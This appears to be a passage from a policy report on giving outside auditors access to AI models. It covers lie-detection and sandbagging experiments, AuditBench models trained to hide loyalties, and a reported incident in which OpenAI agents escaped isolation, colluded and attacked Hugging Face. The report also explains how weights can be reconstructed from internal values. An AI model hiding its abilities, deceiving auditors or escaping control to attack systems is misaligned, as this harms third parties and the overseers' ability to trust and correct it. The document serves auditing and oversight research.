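A larger probe reduced the average error of the parity gap estimate by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This small effect is to be expected, because the parity gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs and can therefore be estimated from the outputs alone.

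More compute helps partly because of the probe's design. With 100 queries, the probe in the main analysis took 5,450 numbers as input, and its smallest versions processed them with one neuron per layer. An auditor who just subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's needs almost no computing power.

In the second task, the owner sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might answer a query about a refused applicant with the approval its model gave a similar applicant. The owner chose a substitute response with the opposite decision but similar confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

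A probe given only decisions stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other resources, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little, and a larger probe rarely helped.

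The third task used transcripts from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had answered true-or-false questions on simple facts, sometimes with instructions to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not those instructions, and its training transcripts were labelled honest or lying. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

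| Information available to the probe | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor with log-probabilities matched the best text-only result with about a third as many transcripts. On average, 100 transcripts with access to the first hidden layer gave better results than 3,000 without it, the most tested. Deeper layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

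How well extra transcripts made up for shallower access varied between models. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with log-probabilities gave 0.856, slightly better than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.849). On Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities gave only 0.884, far below the 0.983 from 100 transcripts with the hidden layer. An access rule based on one model could therefore give auditors of another model too much or too little access.

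### How far the results reach

The first two tasks used classifiers with five input features, trained on synthetic data. The researchers also needed over a thousand models with known properties to train each probe, which an auditor examining one bank would not have.

The value of access in the second task depended heavily on how the owner cheated. When the owner chose the nearest input with the opposite decision, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. An owner might also invent false internal values, which the experiment didn't test. An auditor with the weights could recalculate each answer.

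The second task also weakens the fairness result, because an auditor who sees only decisions can't tell whether the answers behind a measured gap are genuine. The auditor may therefore need internal access, or another safeguard against false answers, even to measure something that depends only on outputs.

Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The difference between two lower bounds can exaggerate the value of access, and for lies it probably does. The text probe received compressed word counts, which ignore word order. Under the dataset's labelling rules, the lies were wrong answers to simple factual questions and the honest replies were right ones. An auditor could have told them apart by checking the answers in an encyclopaedia, without any internal access.

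The probes also learned to recognise one kind of lie much better than lying in general. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. In one of these, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user announced a harmful purpose. For probes with hidden layers, more training transcripts slightly lowered this average. The dataset's creators had identified these lies by asking the models similar questions in a neutral setting, which requires only query access, so a well-chosen second question may be more useful to an auditor than access to a model's hidden layers.

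An auditing game with human investigators also gives limited evidence that deeper access improves audits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models, two of which hid their abilities on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly using transcripts, special prompts and probes on the models' activations. When the referee also let the team fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

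In an auditing game, fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its abilities. It sometimes improved honest models too, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart. A gain of one correct answer out of five is also weak evidence that a model was hiding its abilities. The auditors could inspect activations from the start, so the game shows the benefit of being able to train a model rather than of seeing inside it.

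Black-box tools did better in a larger comparison. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

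Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, but one designed to make the target more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It sometimes used a tool too little or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, so a stronger investigator might gain more from internal access.

Internal access may still matter for measuring bias in language models, where auditors can't test every way of describing a person. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) presents a white-box method that often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test found little. A different set of black-box queries then confirmed the bias. Internal access helped find it, but better-chosen black-box queries could have found it too.

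### What substitution means for copying

Where queries can replace internal access, auditors need many answers from the model, as do people trying to copy it. The classifiers in the fairness task each learned from 5,000 examples. Measuring a gap to within one point takes 38,400 queries, which would give the auditor more than seven times as many examples. Anyone who obtained those answers could probably train a close surrogate.

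The risk is much smaller for the lie-detection audit. At 50 tokens per reply, its 3,000 transcripts contain 150,000 tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the lowest estimate for what DeepSeek collected from Claude. The interface features that help auditors are a greater concern. The three best tools in AuditBench let the investigator write the start of a reply or send text outside the usual chat format. People trying to copy a model can also use log-probabilities and the ability to write the start of a reply.

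A small amount of internal information could reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In the lie-detection task, the probe received only 256 numbers per reply, compressed from a hidden layer of between 5,120 and 8,192. With those numbers, 100 transcripts gave better results than 3,000 without them. A provider worried about copying might prefer releasing the numbers to answering 30 times as many queries, although Goyal and colleagues didn't measure how much they would help someone copy the model.

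## Access arrangements for auditors that limit copying

A company that gives an auditor deeper access exposes something that ordinary customers never see. It can choose among several arrangements, which differ in what the auditor can measure and in what would get out if the auditor leaked it or was hacked.

### Public interfaces with legal protection

An auditor who uses a model as an ordinary customer can measure the service as the public receives it, including the effect of any filters or altered answers. A hacker who stole the auditor's records would get only answers that anyone could have bought. The provider is a bigger problem, because its terms may forbid reverse engineering and it can close the auditor's account.

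Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers who test models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this work, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Universities or other outside bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies wouldn't choose their own evaluators.

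The legal promise suits a journalist who wants to keep an investigation secret, because the company can judge after publication whether the journalist met the conditions. The technical promise is harder to reconcile with secrecy, but an outside body could keep the names of vetted researchers and, when a detector flags an account, confirm that it belongs to one of them.

Safe harbours that protect auditors' accounts from suspension would also appeal to people who want to copy a model. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to cover only auditors who follow established best practices. A company could, for example, limit this protection to a fixed number of queries and require researchers to delete any surrogate model they build.

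### Registered accounts

A company can also register an auditor's account, raise its rate limit and switch off some of its filters. The auditor can then look for rarer failures and distinguish the model's behaviour from the filters'. But the account becomes more useful to a thief or a dishonest auditor. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses.

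A cap on the total number of queries limits the damage better than a daily limit. If the daily limit is 100,000 queries and the company takes five days to notice that someone has stolen the auditor's password, the thief can collect 500,000 answers. That is more than three times what Anthropic says DeepSeek took from Claude. If the company instead caps the whole audit at 40,000 queries, which is enough to measure one gap between two groups to within a percentage point, the thief can collect at most 40,000 answers.

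### Research interfaces

A research interface can provide de facto white-box access. The auditor sends instructions, such as "calculate this gradient" or "train the model further on these examples", and the company's servers carry them out and return the results. Casper and colleagues describe one design in which auditors get a mock model and mock data they can fully inspect. The auditors develop their tests on these, then submit the tests to run on the real model.

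Keeping the weights on the company's servers doesn't always keep them secret. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor may be able to reconstruct weights from some internal values, such as the product of each weight and the activation it multiplies. If a neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives activations of 3 and 4, the products are 6 and −4. An auditor who also knows the activations can divide the products by them and recover both weights from a single query.

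Returning the values that enter and leave a layer can be just as revealing. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $n$ columns, then $n$ independent inputs, placed side by side in a matrix $X$, and the matching outputs $Y$ give

$$W = Y X^{-1}.$$

In a language model, each token in a prompt supplies one such pair. In principle, a single prompt of 8,192 tokens could reveal a layer that takes 8,192 inputs, although rounding errors would make the result less exact. The lie-detection probes described earlier read values between larger blocks of the network, and this algebra wouldn't work on those values because the computation inside a block is not linear.

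By contrast, an auditor who received 1,000 actual weights from a model with 70 billion would have one weight in 70 million, which is almost useless for copying the model. A rule that only banned sharing weights would forbid this disclosure but allow the dangerous case. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers need a way to object to specific requests and have someone rule on them.

Limiting the volume of results protects a model's weights well. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and an interface that returned one megabyte a day would need 383 years to release them. Reconstructing the weights from the results doesn't avoid the limit, because nobody can infer more information than they have received. But a megabyte holds roughly 250,000 tokens of text, so the same limit protects much less against someone who trains a surrogate on the answers.

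### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. In an audit, the company and the auditor first agree on a program and check the attestation. The company then sends its encrypted model, the auditor sends encrypted test questions, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed on, such as a failure rate.

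With an enclave, the company never sees the auditor's questions, so it can't prepare the model for them, and the auditor never holds the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require every party to be online at the same time. They also think such tools probably have to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

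The auditor can run only the agreed program, so investigating an odd result means negotiating another one. An attestation shows which program ran but doesn't limit its output, and a program that printed a million answers would leak as much as any other interface that returned them. Someone with physical control of the server may also be able to attack the hardware, which puts the auditor's questions at risk if the company hosts the enclave and the model's weights at risk if the auditor does.

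### On-site work

Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, in a secure room where they have full white-box access. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts from about 80 countries. Auditors on site can follow up on a surprising result immediately and question the staff who built the model. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens.

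An auditor can easily remember how a company trains its models, though not 140 gigabytes of weights. Casper and colleagues think confidentiality contracts could reduce the risk of auditors leaking what they learn to about the level of risk that employees pose. Employees may even pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But without laws to support these contracts, it is unclear whether a company could enforce them as firmly against auditors as against its own staff.

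| Arrangement | What the auditor can measure | What could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Public account with a safe harbour | How the service treats the public | Answers that any customer could buy |
| Registered account | Rarer failures, and the model without its filters | Unfiltered answers, up to the query cap |
| Research interface | Also activations, gradients and the effects of fine-tuning | Internal values, possibly enough to rebuild some weights |
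| Secure enclave | Whatever the agreed program computes, on secret questions | The agreed results, or more if someone breaks the hardware |
| On-site work | Also training data, code, records and staff's explanations | What auditors remember or smuggle out |

A company could combine access arrangements, for example by letting many researchers use public accounts, giving a few organisations a research interface, and reserving on-site work for questions that need it.

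### Proposed levels of access

Two groups proposed scales for outside audits in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues grade the model access, information and time that evaluators receive. The last column of the table gives the term from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that they think matches each level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Term in the EU code |
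|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases that are much more capable | The state of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results | More innovative |

The labels in the last column are generous to companies, because a developer that provided only queries and minimal information could say it followed best practice. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time.

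Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. The second requires more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

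AL3 access wouldn't guarantee a high level of assurance, because an auditor with full access to the weights could still be unable to tell whether they belong to the model that customers use.

### What companies grant in practice

Brundage and colleagues describe their first assurance level as the peak of current practice. Auditors often have little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and the research organisation Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They also note improvements in some recent evaluations, including more time and access to the model's written reasoning.

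In September 2026, several AI companies announced they would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first, while OpenAI planned to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Over 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would give evaluators the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

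The terms of evaluators' access are still in dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets. Other ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

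Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually just removed secret details.

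### The review of the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of outside access is the review that followed OpenAI's security incident in July 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to review the incident. They describe the terms of their access and their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

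The auditors spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. The seven agreed questions included what the agents did, how they collaborated, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work.

Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which it hides from customers, and let them question nine of its researchers at some length. Most of the transcripts were very long. Even at a million tokens each, they would total about 1.3 billion tokens, close to the lowest estimate of what DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude. A leak could therefore have been useful to someone trying to copy OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could share the material more easily because the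 investigators worked on its premises.

OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, an account could process 150 billion tokens, the lowest estimate for the campaigns against Claude, in just over six hours. The investigators needed the capacity because they couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits to have AI agents do it.

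Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. Using a rival company's model would have reduced that risk, but would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an openly published model on OpenAI's premises could have avoided both problems, if a good enough one existed.

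OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model that carried out most of the attack, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and depended on the company to select data. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that these might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the new set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Access to raw records would have made this negotiation unnecessary, but asking for more data and checking it against a sample was a good substitute.

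The redactions affected the evidence more than the stated conclusions. The private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a note at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the marked redactions.

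In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, described the limits of the investigation as terrifying. The criticism is fair with regard to scope. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. Fear of copying explains few of these exclusions, because an investigator could judge a company's response from emails and interviews, without access to a model.

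### What the rules require

Most of this access is voluntary. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face incident didn't trigger a report under California's SB 53. The law covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", and its category for dangerous model behaviour excludes behaviour during an evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

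The EU's AI Act gives public authorities more power than it gives private auditors. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. For some high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, an approved testing body can demand the trained model and its parameters once other reasonable methods have failed. Developers of credit-scoring systems normally check the systems themselves instead. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

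The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define what that means in practice. The code is more specific about monitoring after release, when signatories should, with some exceptions, offer evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet certain conditions, which amounts to a safe harbour. The code doesn't specify whether a company should provide access through an enclave, a research interface or a room on its own premises.

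Under SB 315, Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The annual schedule alone doesn't determine the audits' depth, since a yearly audit could involve querying a model or inspecting its weights.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The White House announced the deadline on December 3 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). It implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. Neither deadline specifies how much the auditors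 may see or how they must protect it.

Semafor reported that the government also runs its own voluntary reviews, under a framework it told companies it would not publish. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, is one of the bills that would make audits compulsory. According to Nolan (2026), it would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A legal duty to accept audits would strengthen auditors' bargaining position, but companies could still argue over every file unless the final text also specified what access auditors get.

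### Objections and replies

Auditors who need a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation and worries about losing both the job and future invitations if his report is unflattering. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, doesn't cover pending job offers and can't address the hope of future access. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes extensive funding and staffing ties between the forum's twelve member organisations and the AI industry.

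The investigation of the Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for this concern. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some judgments during drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and METR took no payment beyond the free credits, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without this pressure.

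The usual response is to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The forum's letter calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A regulator could also assign auditors, which would give them less reason to please a company in the hope of being invited back.

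Some security measures make auditors more financially dependent on the companies they audit. An auditor allowed to work for only one company at a time could lose all its income if that company dropped it, whereas one with five equal clients would lose a fifth. A ban on moving staff between clients during an audit would protect secrets with less harm to independence, because the auditing organisation could still serve several companies with separate teams.

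An internal audit department that reports to the board would avoid most of the exposure. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that in-house teams pose less of a security risk than outside firms but raise more doubts about independence. They favour a mixed model where an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. This may suit a board that wants to know whether the company's controls work, but the public would still have to trust a department the company employs.

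A second objection is that companies can use security as a pretext for refusing access. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The copying campaigns show that companies have real secrets, so a rule that ignored them would be unreasonable. But a rule could require a company that refuses a request to identify the sensitive information, explain how a leak would help a copier, and offer a safer way to answer the same question. If an auditor asks for activations, the company could run the auditor's probe itself and return the scores. An outside arbitrator, as Casper and colleagues suggest, could then compare the auditor's request with the company's alternative. The forum's letter would let companies redact findings only for a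 limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as security and privacy.

The third objection is that every auditor gives hackers another target. If ten organisations each had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18%. Limiting this risk conflicts with the forum's wish for companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, but they don't cite measured leak rates.

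The harm from a breach depends on what the auditor holds. If ten auditors each had a copy of the weights, the model could be stolen from any of them. Auditors who used enclaves or worked on the company's premises would have only results and notes on their own computers, and a separate watermark for each auditor could help trace leaked text. They would still remember what they learned, as do employees who leave for a competitor.
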